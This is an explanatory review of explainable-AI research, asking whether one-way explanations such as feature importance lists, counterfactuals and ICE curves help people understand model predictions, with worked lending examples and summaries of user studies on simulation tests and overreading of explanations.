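# Why one-way explanations often fail to help people understand AI predictions

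## One-way explanations, two-way explanations and how understanding is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops methods for making the predictions of machine-learned models understandable to people. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The people who act on these predictions or are affected by them usually cannot tell from the model itself why it made them. Developers therefore attach an explanation, often a chart or a list of the factors that most influenced the prediction.

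Most of these explanations are one-way. The system produces them, the person reads them, and the exchange ends. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual explanation as "one-shot, non-personalized and one-way". Drawing on earlier reviews, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that static explanations still predominate, although interest in interactive ones is growing. Whether the one-way form itself causes people to misunderstand AI predictions is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how researchers measure understanding.

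### One lending model, explained four ways

Suppose a bank scores applicants on four inputs. Everyone starts at 50 points. Income adds one point for every £1,000 between £30,000 and £40,000. Debt subtracts one point for every percentage point above 20% of income and adds one for every percentage point below. Each missed payment in the past two years subtracts 6 points, and each year in the current job adds 2, up to five years. The bank approves anyone with 60 points or more. Applicants don't see these rules.

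One applicant earns £34,000, has debts worth 32% of her income, missed one payment and has held her job for six years. She scores 46, and the bank declines her.

A feature importance list assigns each input a share of the gap between her score and a baseline. Here the baseline is 62, the score of a typical applicant.

| Input | Her value | Typical applicant | Contribution to her score |
|---|---|---|---|
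| Debt as a share of income | 32% | 24% | −8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| Income | £34,000 | £38,000 | −4 |
| Years in current job | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The contributions add up to −16, the change from 62 to 46. Because this toy model just sums its parts, nobody can dispute the division. When inputs interact, developers have to choose a convention for splitting the credit, and different conventions can produce different lists of contributions.

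A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. One for her might be that with debts at 24% of income and no missed payment, the score would have been 60 and the bank would have approved the loan. Cutting debt to 18% of income and changing nothing else would also have led to approval. The system's designer chooses which of these explanations she sees.

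An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots her score against one input while the others stay fixed. For income, the curve starts at 42 points at £30,000, rises to 52 at £40,000 and then stays flat. She can see from the curve that no pay rise alone would get her the loan, which she could not have worked out from the −4 in the list.

In a what-if query, she enters a change of her own and the system returns the new prediction. She might try halving her debt to 16% of income, and get 62 and an approval. She might then try earning £40,000 with debts at 24%, and get exactly 60. The ICE curve already shows the answer to any what-if query about income alone, so the two differ less than they first seem to. But the curve doesn't cover the second query, which changes two inputs at once, or any other combination that the designer did not anticipate.

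The list, the counterfactual and the curve are one-way explanations because the system presents them in a fixed form that the person cannot question, change or probe. Many papers call them static. A two-way, or interactive, explanation responds to the person's questions, changed inputs or signs of misunderstanding. A conversational explanation is a two-way explanation in the form of a dialogue, with preset or freely worded questions.

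A dashboard that shows the list, the counterfactual and the curve side by side gives the applicant more to read, but it is still one-way because nothing she does changes what it shows. Mindlin and colleagues gave one group of participants a page like this, a written report with every available explanation, while another group got their explanations by selecting questions. Adding sliders that recompute the score would make the dashboard two-way, even without any typing.

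Some explanations are hard to classify as one-way or two-way. In *X-SYS*, a proposed design for explanation software, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as interactive if users' actions can change which model or explanation they see, compare or test. Switching from one ready-made chart to another meets that definition. But choosing among prewritten answers is a much weaker exchange than testing a case of one's own, so when researchers report that interaction helped or failed to help, readers may want to check which kind they offered.

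### Where the claim about one-way explanations comes from

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) state the claim clearly in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They were trying to explain why people with AI help usually do better than people alone on hard prediction tasks, but seldom better than the AI alone. They described static explanations as a "one-way conversation" from AI to human, and hypothesised that this is insufficient for people to understand AI predictions.

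That was a hypothesis to motivate an experiment, which gave mixed results. The experiment also tested a slightly different claim. Liu and colleagues measured participants' decisions, their agreement with the AI and how useful they found its help, but not how well participants could predict the model, which is closer to what most people would mean by understanding it.

For support they cited two reviews of research on human explanation. The first, Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), does argue that explanation is social. Miller distinguishes the mental work of finding a cause, the resulting explanation, and the social process of transferring knowledge from the explainer to the person who asked. For the social part he relies on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who modelled explanation as a conversation. On Hilton's account, listing true causes isn't enough, because a good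 explanation has to answer the question asked and should leave out what the person already knows.

The evidence for this is about how people explain things to one another. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone they believed already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They chose causes that the listener seemed not to know. In another experiment, participants predicted a student's grades from his weekly study hours, and their predictions became less extreme when the researchers added irrelevant details about him. This second result gives some reason to doubt that adding information to a dashboard always improves it.

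Neither experiment compared two-way AI explanations with one-way ones, or tested whether listeners understood more when they could reply. Miller argues that in many settings an explaining system will have to be interactive, and asks what it should do when the person does not accept the explanation it selected. He adds that the interaction need not be verbal, since people can ask a question by manipulating something on a screen. This supports treating a slider as a way of asking, but it is still an argument by analogy from human conversation to software.

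The other review gives less support than the citation suggests. Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations* (2006) is about explanation in an individual's reasoning. She lists the communicative aspects of explanation among the topics she leaves out, although she describes explanations in social terms as "the currency in which we exchange beliefs". Much of her evidence concerns people explaining things to themselves. For example, schoolchildren who practised problems such as 7 + 3 + 4 = 7 + __ did better on new problems involving subtraction if researchers had prompted them to explain the material to themselves. Findings like this suggest that the learner's own work matters, and a learner can do that work alone with a fixed text. So if a two-way explanation does help, it may be because the person had to think up a question, with the system's tailored reply adding little.

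### What each measure of understanding can miss

Researchers can measure whether an explanation worked in several ways. These measures give conflicting results often enough that a result on one is weak evidence about the others.

In a simulation test, people predict what the model will output for given inputs. Experimenters may use cases the participants have not seen, or change an input in a familiar case and ask for the new output. Both versions test a person's mental model, their picture of how the system behaves. Mindlin and colleagues classify what the test measures as functional understanding, which is enough to anticipate the system, as opposed to structural understanding of its inner workings. Someone could predict our lending model very well with the rule "debt and missed payments lead to rejection" without knowing that income above £40,000 makes no difference, provided that no test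 case depends on it. When there are two possible outputs, someone guessing at random gets half of them right on average.

Comprehension questions are about the explanation itself. Liu and colleagues used them in their training phase, asking participants after each example to pick out one feature that pushed the prediction up and one that pushed it down. For most participants, colours on the same screen marked the answers, so a correct answer showed that they had read the colours properly. This is worth checking because people who misread a display cannot learn much from it, but it does not show that they could say anything about the next case. Miller reports the philosopher Michael Scriven's argument that recalling what one has been told does not prove understanding, and that a proper examination needs new questions.

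Experimenters can also ask people to find the model's errors. Organisations often want this from human oversight, but it requires knowledge of the world as well as of the model. An experienced loan officer may catch a bad score without reading the explanation, while a newcomer may understand the scoring rule perfectly and still see nothing wrong with its result.

Felt understanding is how well people say they understand. It is easy to collect, and Mindlin and colleagues find that research on conversational explanations has mostly relied on subjective feedback of this kind. They worry that developers may end up making systems more likeable. Psychological research gives grounds for this worry. Lombrozo notes that a sense of understanding accompanies explanations, and Keil (2006), in *Explanation and Understanding*, observes that laypeople's explanations are often dramatically incomplete in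 ways that are hard to notice. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate one's understanding of how something works the illusion of explanatory depth, and people who have it will sincerely report high understanding.

Reliance describes how people act on an AI's output. Overreliance (some papers say overtrust) means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers have to count the two separately, because a general rise in agreement with the AI reduces under-reliance but increases overreliance. People can rely on a model appropriately without understanding it. For example, a person might do well by following the model whenever it displays high confidence, without ever looking at the explanation.

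The last common measure is the accuracy of the final decision. Liu and colleagues point out that in a yes-or-no task, this equals the share of cases where the person accepts a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one. Accuracy matters most in practice, but it is the weakest measure of understanding because people can raise it by copying a model that is more accurate than they are. Researchers therefore look for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which a person cannot achieve by copying the model.

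An invented example shows how much the results of these measures can differ. Two loan officers use the lending model on 20 past applicants, all of whom got a loan, so the bank knows who repaid. The model is right about 15 and wrong about 5, all seasonal workers at a local cannery. Their contracts restart every spring, so the model always counts them as having zero years in their current job, and their scores fall below 60 although they repay reliably. The first officer has studied the importance lists closely. The second skims them, but she grew up near the cannery. Both also take a simulation test on 20 other profiles.

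| Measure | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation test, out of 20 | 18 | 11 |
| Felt understanding, out of 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Model's errors found, out of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Right final decisions, out of 20 | 15 | 17 |

The first officer understands the model far better and has good reason to think so. He also repeats every one of its mistakes, so his decisions are exactly as good as the model's. The second officer scores close to chance on the simulation test but makes better decisions than the model. An experimenter who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the explanations worked for him and failed for her. An experimenter who saw only the last row would conclude the opposite, even though the explanations had very little to do with that result.

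### Why the first test has to come before any explanation

Even a well-chosen simulation test misleads if people take it only after reading the explanations. Most adults already expect a lender to dislike debt and missed payments. Suppose participants use common sense alone to correctly predict a lending model's output for 15 of 20 applicants, then read the explanations and get 16 right. An experimenter who ran only the second test would report 80% accuracy and might credit it to the explanations, which added one correct prediction at most.

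Mindlin and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which compared interactive with static interfaces but did not account for participants' intuition. Hase and Bansal, by contrast, tested people before showing them any explanation and measured the change. In Mindlin and colleagues' own study, participants first classify cases from their existing knowledge, without seeing any model outputs, and the final test reuses the same cases. Mindlin and colleagues also adjust the final scores for the difficulty of each case, using a statistical method called Item Response Theory.

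The choice of cases matters as much as the timing. If the model nearly always behaves as common sense would predict, people can predict most of its decisions before seeing an explanation, so no explanation can improve their accuracy much. The informative cases are those where the model does something common sense wouldn't predict. For example, an applicant who earns £90,000 a year, with five years in the job, no missed payments and debts at 35% of income, scores 55 on the lending model, and the bank declines the loan. Few people would predict that before seeing an explanation, so someone who predicts it correctly afterwards has probably learned something.

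People may not have learned to predict a model's outputs from the explanation, though. They can pick up patterns just by seeing a series of outputs, and they get better at most tasks with practice. Comparing an early test with a later one shows how much a person improved. To attribute the improvement to the explanation, experimenters also need a second, randomly assigned group who see the same outputs without it. To attribute the improvement to interaction, they need a group who get the same explanations in a fixed form.

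## Whether people can predict a model after reading an explanation

People who read a one-way explanation usually predict the model only slightly better than they did before, and the gain is often too small to distinguish from zero. There are exceptions, a few of them large. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that user studies often report conflicting results about understanding and attributed this mainly to differences in method. That seems right for simulation tests, where the results depend a good deal on whether people can still see the explanation when they make their predictions, and on whether it contains anything that applies to the next case.

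### Five explanation methods on two kinds of data

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second test, bringing the total to 39 tests and 2,166 answers. The students tried to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records in a table to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

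In each test, students saw explanations from one of five methods. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input, and students saw the five features it selected and their weights. Anchor gives conditions under which the prediction will very probably stay the same. The Prototype method shows the most similar case from a stored set, with the features that made it similar. The Decision Boundary method, a kind of counterfactual explanation, edits the input step by step until the prediction flips. The Composite method combines all four.

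In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the output for an edited version of that input. They did this twice, the second time with the explanation of the original prediction on screen. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was right exactly half the time, so a student who always gave the true answer would score no better than chance.

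| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The changes are in percentage points. The text and tabular columns combine both tests, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine both kinds of data, so every answer appears twice in the table.

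Only two of the twenty changes were statistically significant: LIME on tabular data (95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points) and Prototype on the counterfactual test (roughly 1 to 18). Even if none of the methods had any effect, twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one significant result by chance, so this is weak evidence for either method. But the intervals are wide, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points. Hase and Bansal urge caution about the results for the same reason.

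The study also had no group that studied the examples a second time without explanations, so some of LIME's 11-point gain could have come from the second look. Probably not much of it did, because students given the other four methods also had a second look, and they gained between 0.3 and 5.3 points on tabular data.

LIME may have done better on the tabular data because every record has the same columns. If a student learns that a column pushed the prediction up for one person, she can try applying that to the next person. The words that mattered in one film review mostly don't appear in the next. Hase and Bansal did not test this, but one of their examples shows the difficulty. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The edits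 flipped the prediction to negative. Anchor explained the original rating by the presence of "bittersweet", which doesn't help once that word is gone. LIME gave tiny weights to five words, which didn't suggest that the prediction would flip. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right.

Composite explanations, which showed students more, did not clearly improve their accuracy on text or tabular data either, although students rated them among the best. More generally, Hase and Bansal found that ratings were poor predictors of who would answer correctly. On the text data, a rating of 5 out of 7 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between a fall of 3 percentage points and a rise of 5.

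Anchor had looked better in an earlier experiment by its inventors, Ribeiro and colleagues. That experiment did not balance cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so participants could score well by knowing the true answers. It also let participants decline to predict, which favours explanations that cover only a few cases.

### When people can see the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a much clearer improvement by showing people the model itself. They recruited 1,250 people online and asked them about apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. A fifth worked without a model. Everyone else saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions.

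After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. The formula groups could still see the formula on screen. The two-input version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant, so participants who saw it could more or less calculate the answer.

Seeing the model's formula helped people when it had two inputs but seems to have hurt when it had eight. People who saw the two-input formula made much smaller errors than the other three groups, by about 0.9 standard deviations according to a rough conversion of the reported test statistic. People who saw the eight-input formula did worst, about 0.6 standard deviations behind the others, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Both results held up in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices divided by ten.

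This test may mostly measure arithmetic, but a small pilot suggests that people also remembered the formula. In the pilot, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-input formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's prediction than other participants did. They seem to have applied the coefficients they remembered to the next apartment, whereas few of the explanations in Hase and Bansal's study let students apply what they had learned to new cases.

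### Predicting a bad price without noticing that it is bad

Being able to predict the model did not help people catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put two unusual apartments at the end of the test, including an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it adds to the price for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In both of the first two experiments, participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than participants who could not. For the other apartment, which had two bathrooms, the researchers found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model.

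The researchers suspected two causes. People who simulate the model well write down a number that is too high, and they may then anchor on it when they give their own estimate. The formula may also distract people from the apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the simulation step, so participants had no guess of their own to anchor on. Those who saw the formula still corrected the model less. A message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. That may be too strong, since this experiment used only the two-input model, which has just two coefficients and a constant. Perhaps people who are multiplying the number of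 bathrooms by $350,000 don't notice that three is unusual for a 350-square-foot apartment.

### Giving a range instead of a single change

One of our loan applicant's counterfactuals gave a single alternative, debts at 18% of her income. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as debts from 8% to 18% of her income. The range covers more cases, so it might give her a better idea of how the model behaves.

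*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with 236 people and a model that priced Dutch houses from ten inputs. Participants got interval counterfactuals, single-point counterfactuals, feature importance scores or no explanation. For the first 20 houses, they saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. The interval group's estimates were closer to the true price than those of the group without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The differences for single-point counterfactuals (0.12) and importance scores (0.10) were not significant.

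The data support a weaker conclusion than Röber and colleagues' claim that interval explanations are clearly superior for understanding. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and 0.16 is very close to 0.12, even though only one of them was statistically significant at the 5% level. The measure is also a problem because participants could see the AI's prediction while they estimated the true price, so they could have become more accurate just by copying it. The interval group did choose to rely on the AI more often later in the experiment, when they had full information about the house.

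The second part of the experiment was a proper simulation test. Participants saw 20 houses without predictions or explanations and estimated the AI's prediction for each. The four groups did not differ significantly. Röber and colleagues acknowledge limited transfer of understanding. They also report that several earlier experiments on single-point counterfactuals found that people performed better on objective tests, while others did not.

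### A useful explanation against an empty one

The strongest recent evidence for one-way explanations comes from an experiment in which the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose when someone should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. An online calculator supplied the best age for each scenario, so people's performance on the task measured how well they could predict the calculator's answers.

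Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answer after each. One group got only the answers. Another also got placebic explanations, which sound like explanations but contain no new information, for instance that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual. The third group got what Shymanski and colleagues call actionable explanations. For the same person, this group was told that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then did ten new scenarios without explanations.

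| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group's test error was about half a year lower than the placebic group's (p = .0025). It was about four months lower than that of the group without explanations, but this difference was not quite significant (p = .073). The actionable group also earned significantly larger bonuses than the group without explanations (p = .036). Bonuses depended on the accuracy of the same answers, with no payment for errors of four years or more. These results suggest a real but modest benefit. The group without explanations cut its error by about four months between practice and test. If the practice and test scenarios were equally hard, seeing the right answers reduced people's error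 about as much as adding actionable explanations did.

Participants' satisfaction would not have revealed any of this. It did not differ significantly between the three groups after the practice phase, and people liked the AI agent about equally whether its explanations were useful or empty. Pičulin et al. (2025), in *Position*, criticize most user studies for lacking features such as a baseline comparison or placebo explanations. The choice of comparison matters here because the benefit of actionable explanations looks about 50% larger when they are compared with placebo explanations than with no explanations.

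The calculator was not a machine-learned model, and the people who wrote the explanations knew how it worked. Shymanski and colleagues therefore showed that people can learn from a one-way explanation written by a well-informed author, but not whether software can write such an explanation for an opaque model.

### Why some explanations carry over to new cases

Unlike the advice about long lifespans, which applies to everyone with a long lifespan, the −4 for income in our loan applicant's importance list applies only to her. A reader would have to compare many such lists to work out the rule behind them.

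*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people find a rule like this for themselves. The study showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find. A heatmap highlighted where to look, but people had to work out the rule from feedback on 20 practice curves. They then predicted the class of 20 new curves with the heatmap but without feedback.

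When the heatmap was in exactly the right place, people predicted 69% of the new curves correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%, accuracy was 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, but accuracy at 70% and 55% was significantly lower than with a perfect heatmap. No group worked without heatmaps, but the 55% group is a reasonable substitute because they did the same task and scored close to chance. Compared with that group, accurate heatmaps raised accuracy by about 16 points. Even with perfect heatmaps, some people scored very well while others stayed near chance, and Baer and colleagues could not say why.

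That is a bigger gain than any in Hase and Bansal's study, perhaps partly because nobody could guess the answers beforehand. Hase and Bansal's students already predicted 63% to 71% of outputs correctly before they saw an explanation, which left less to learn. But explanations don't always help people who start with poor predictions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants predicted a text model only slightly better than random guessing, and explanations did not help, even though participants could edit the training examples and see how the predictions changed. They did no better with a simple linear model, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret. That model counted words and gave each one its own weight, so learning a few weights from a few examples would not have improved anyone's predictions much.

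This fits the apartment experiments, where eight inputs were too many. But *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) found that the size of an explanation made no significant difference to how well people predicted a model. The 340 participants received a decision tree, a list of weights, or a mixture of the two, which approximated a whole model that either graded wines or sorted mushrooms into poisonous and edible. The lists had three or six factors and the trees had two or three levels. The number of inputs may matter less when people only have to choose between two outputs, because a rough sense of the weights is enough for that, while the apartment participants had to name a price. The groups were also fairly small, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues had excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension screening.

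In the experiment, people who used the decision tree predicted the model better when the tree was on screen. With it in view, they correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs and 74.8% of the wine outputs. When they had to remember it, they predicted 63.9% of both correctly. People who had learned from a list of weights did about as well from memory as with the list in view. They predicted 72.3% of the wine outputs correctly from memory, more than people who had to recall the tree. Everyone had seen some explanation by then, so these figures do not show how much either format helped beyond feedback alone.

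Memory probably explains some of the other results too. The two-input formula helped most while people could look at it. Hase and Bansal's Prototype method did well only on the counterfactual test, where the explanation was on screen, and some students said they struggled to remember what they had learned for the forward test. Röber and colleagues found no difference once the explanations were out of sight. In ordinary use, an explanation usually appears with the prediction it explains, so a loan officer who can see the explanation doesn't need to guess the output. Understanding the system would help her predict its output for the next applicant before it has scored him, but these explanations seldom improved such predictions.

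How well people seem to understand a model also depends on the form of the test. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked people to change one input so that the wine model's output would flip, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees, well below their accuracy at predicting outputs. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommendations, also found that counterfactual questions were harder than predicting the model or finding its errors. Researchers have begun to use simulation tests on explanations that language models write for their own answers, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Some now replace the human participants with language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations.

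People can also score well on a simulation test and still have a wrong idea of the model. Baer and colleagues asked their participants afterwards what pattern the AI had used. Some who had accurately predicted the AI's behavior described the wrong pattern.

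## How readers draw conclusions an explanation does not support

People can get a wrong idea of a model even from an explanation that contains no errors. Every explanation leaves some questions about a prediction unanswered, possibly including the reader's own, and the screen usually doesn't show which ones. In the experiments below, most people assumed something about how the explanation works and reasoned from that to an answer, rather than concluding that they couldn't tell.

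The scope of an explanation is the set of conclusions it can support. Conclusions outside the scope may still be true. Our declined loan applicant has a −8 next to debt in her importance list. If she concludes that paying off debt would raise her score, she is right, because in that model less debt always means more points. But she can't have learned this from the −8. She already believed that lenders dislike debt, and the −8 matched that belief.

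### Two applicants with the same −8

It is less obvious how many past loans a lender wants an applicant to have had. Suppose the bank adds this number as a fifth input, n, and the model gives 20 − 2(n − 4)² points for it. Applicants with four loans get the most points, and others lose points for having too little borrowing history or too much. Applicants get an average of 10 points for this input. The model still adds up the points for each input, so this input's contribution in the importance list is the applicant's points minus 10.

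| Number of loans | Points | Contribution in the list | Effect of one more loan on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −8 | +10 |
| 2 | 12 | +2 | +6 |
| 4 | 20 | +10 | −2 |
| 7 | 2 | −8 | −14 |

The applicants with one loan and seven loans both see a contribution of −8 for their number of loans, but one more loan would raise the first applicant's score by 10 points and lower the second's by 14. The importance list alone doesn't show this difference, because it compares each applicant with the average rather than measuring how the score changes with the number of loans. A reader who assumes that a negative contribution means "too low" will give the first applicant good advice and the second bad advice. A reader who assumes it means "too high" will give the first bad advice and the second good advice.

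An ICE curve of the score against the number of loans shows at once whether another loan would raise or lower an applicant's score, since one applicant is on the rising part of the curve and the other is on the falling part. But a reader may then assume that a steep curve means an important input. The applicant with four loans is at the flat top, where one loan more or fewer would lower her score by only 2 points, yet the number of loans contributes +10 to her score, more than it does for anyone else. The applicant with two loans is on a steep stretch, where one loan fewer would lower her score by 10 points, but the number of loans contributes only +2. To work out contributions from the curve, a reader would also need the average of 10, which the curve doesn't show.

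Readers can also draw unsupported conclusions from counterfactuals. Suppose the applicant with one loan scores 52, and her debts contribute −12. A second loan would raise her score to 62 and get her approved, so the bank might send her a counterfactual that mentions only loans. She would be wrong to conclude that her short borrowing history lowered her score the most, because her debts lowered it more.

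### How often people go beyond a faithful explanation

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people draw such conclusions. The study recruited 200 people in the UK, about four in five of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Xuan and colleagues chose very simple models so that every explanation would be perfectly faithful, meaning that it reflected what produced the model's output. False conclusions therefore couldn't have come from inaccurate explanations.

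Participants saw four explanations:

- a list of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changed as two measurements varied
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. For example, one statement about the importance list said that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. Participants could not infer this because the list showed how important each measurement was, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk.

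On the answerable statements, people were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the importance list, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. On the unanswerable ones, most people drew a definite conclusion that the explanation didn't support. They were right 39% of the time with the counterfactual, and a rough conversion of the reported regression coefficients puts the other three between 20% and 27%. Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so people did worse than chance with all but the counterfactual.

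Confidence did not help identify who had gone wrong. With the importance list or the model itself, people who wrongly judged the unanswerable statement true or false were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. With the other two explanations, there was no significant difference.

The paper's title refers to a further claim, that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the main regression, readers did not do significantly worse on unanswerable statements with the map or the importance list than with the model itself. Each explanation was also tested with its own statements, so some of the differences between explanations may be due to how tricky the statements were.

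### What nine people assumed about one credit score

The experiment did not reveal how people arrived at their wrong answers. To find out, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviews concerned a neural network that used six inputs to score requests for a higher credit limit and had given an applicant called Alex 31 out of 100. Participants saw a feature importance chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. They answered the same four questions about each and explained how they reached their answers.

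The table gives the number of participants who drew an answer from an explanation that could not support it.

| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three inputs affected Alex's score most? | Answerable | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did his value of this input raise or lower his score? | Answerable | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would increasing this input raise or lower his score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Answerable |
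| What could he change to reach 50? | 3 of 9 | Answerable | Answerable |

People generally answered correctly when the explanation could answer the question. When it couldn't, they made the mistakes in our loan-count example. One participant concluded from Alex's negative contributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Another picked the on-time payment rate as the biggest influence on Alex's score because its curve was the steepest. Seven people assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual had mattered most.

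All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants. They would have been right about the shape of the curves for our bank's model, because each input has the same effect for everyone. In a neural network, however, the effect of one input can depend on the others. All nine also read the effects of several changes from separate ICE curves and added them up. Xuan and colleagues say ICE curves can be used this way, but it is only safe if the inputs don't interact.

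Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, a term from software engineering, where a leaky abstraction is a simplification that works until someone needs to know a detail it hides. An importance chart hides the fact that it compares an applicant with an average. Readers can ignore this if they only want to know which input counted most, but they need to know it if they want to work out what to change.

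Giving people the missing explanation did not always help. In the second stage of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations side by side, so the answer to every question was on the screen, but many kept relying on the one they found most intuitive. One participant had ranked the inputs from the ICE curves, saw that the importance chart seemed to give the same ranking, and took this as proof that the curves were a sound way to rank them. Another could not understand the increases and decreases in the importance chart and kept using the curves for everything.

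In the third stage, participants asked questions of a conversational explainer, which matched each question to an explanation that could answer it. They found the right information more easily, but often kept their earlier beliefs about the first explanation. One participant still considered the inputs in a counterfactual important after reading the importance chart. Another was confused that a ranking for the whole model differed from the ranking for Alex. The explainer had given both rankings but had not explained why they could differ.

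Nine interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The participants had also given their answers aloud before they saw the other explanations, and people can be reluctant to take back something they have just said. The questions themselves may have encouraged overreading, since asking which three inputs mattered most implies that the explanation contains the answer. That is less of a concern in Xuan and colleagues' online experiment, where every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation".

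### Stating the scope and supplying the right explanation

The online experiment tested a system called the Explanation Navigator. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, identifies what the user wants to know and checks the question against a prepared description of the current explanation, which covers its purpose, how the software generates it and what people cannot conclude from it. If the current explanation can't answer the question, the system explains why and shows one that can. For example, if someone looking at an ICE curve asks which factor mattered most, the system might reply that the curve varies one factor while the others stay fixed, so it can't be used to rank them, and then show the importance chart. Ordinary software computes the explanations, which reduces the risk of made-up numbers from the language model.

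Xuan and colleagues took this approach from research on refutation texts, which state a common misconception, explain why it is wrong, and give the correct account. They cite findings that these texts change people's minds more effectively than correct information alone.

The 316 participants each saw one kind of explanation, either feature importance charts or ICE curves, and first studied two sample applicants. One group had only the explanation and a brief note on what it shows. A second group could also question a limited version of the Navigator, which stated the scope but did not give another explanation. The third group used the full system. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, with the explanation in view but without the chat. Four questions could be answered from the explanation, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

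| Correct answers | Explanation only | Scope stated | Scope stated and right explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature importance, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

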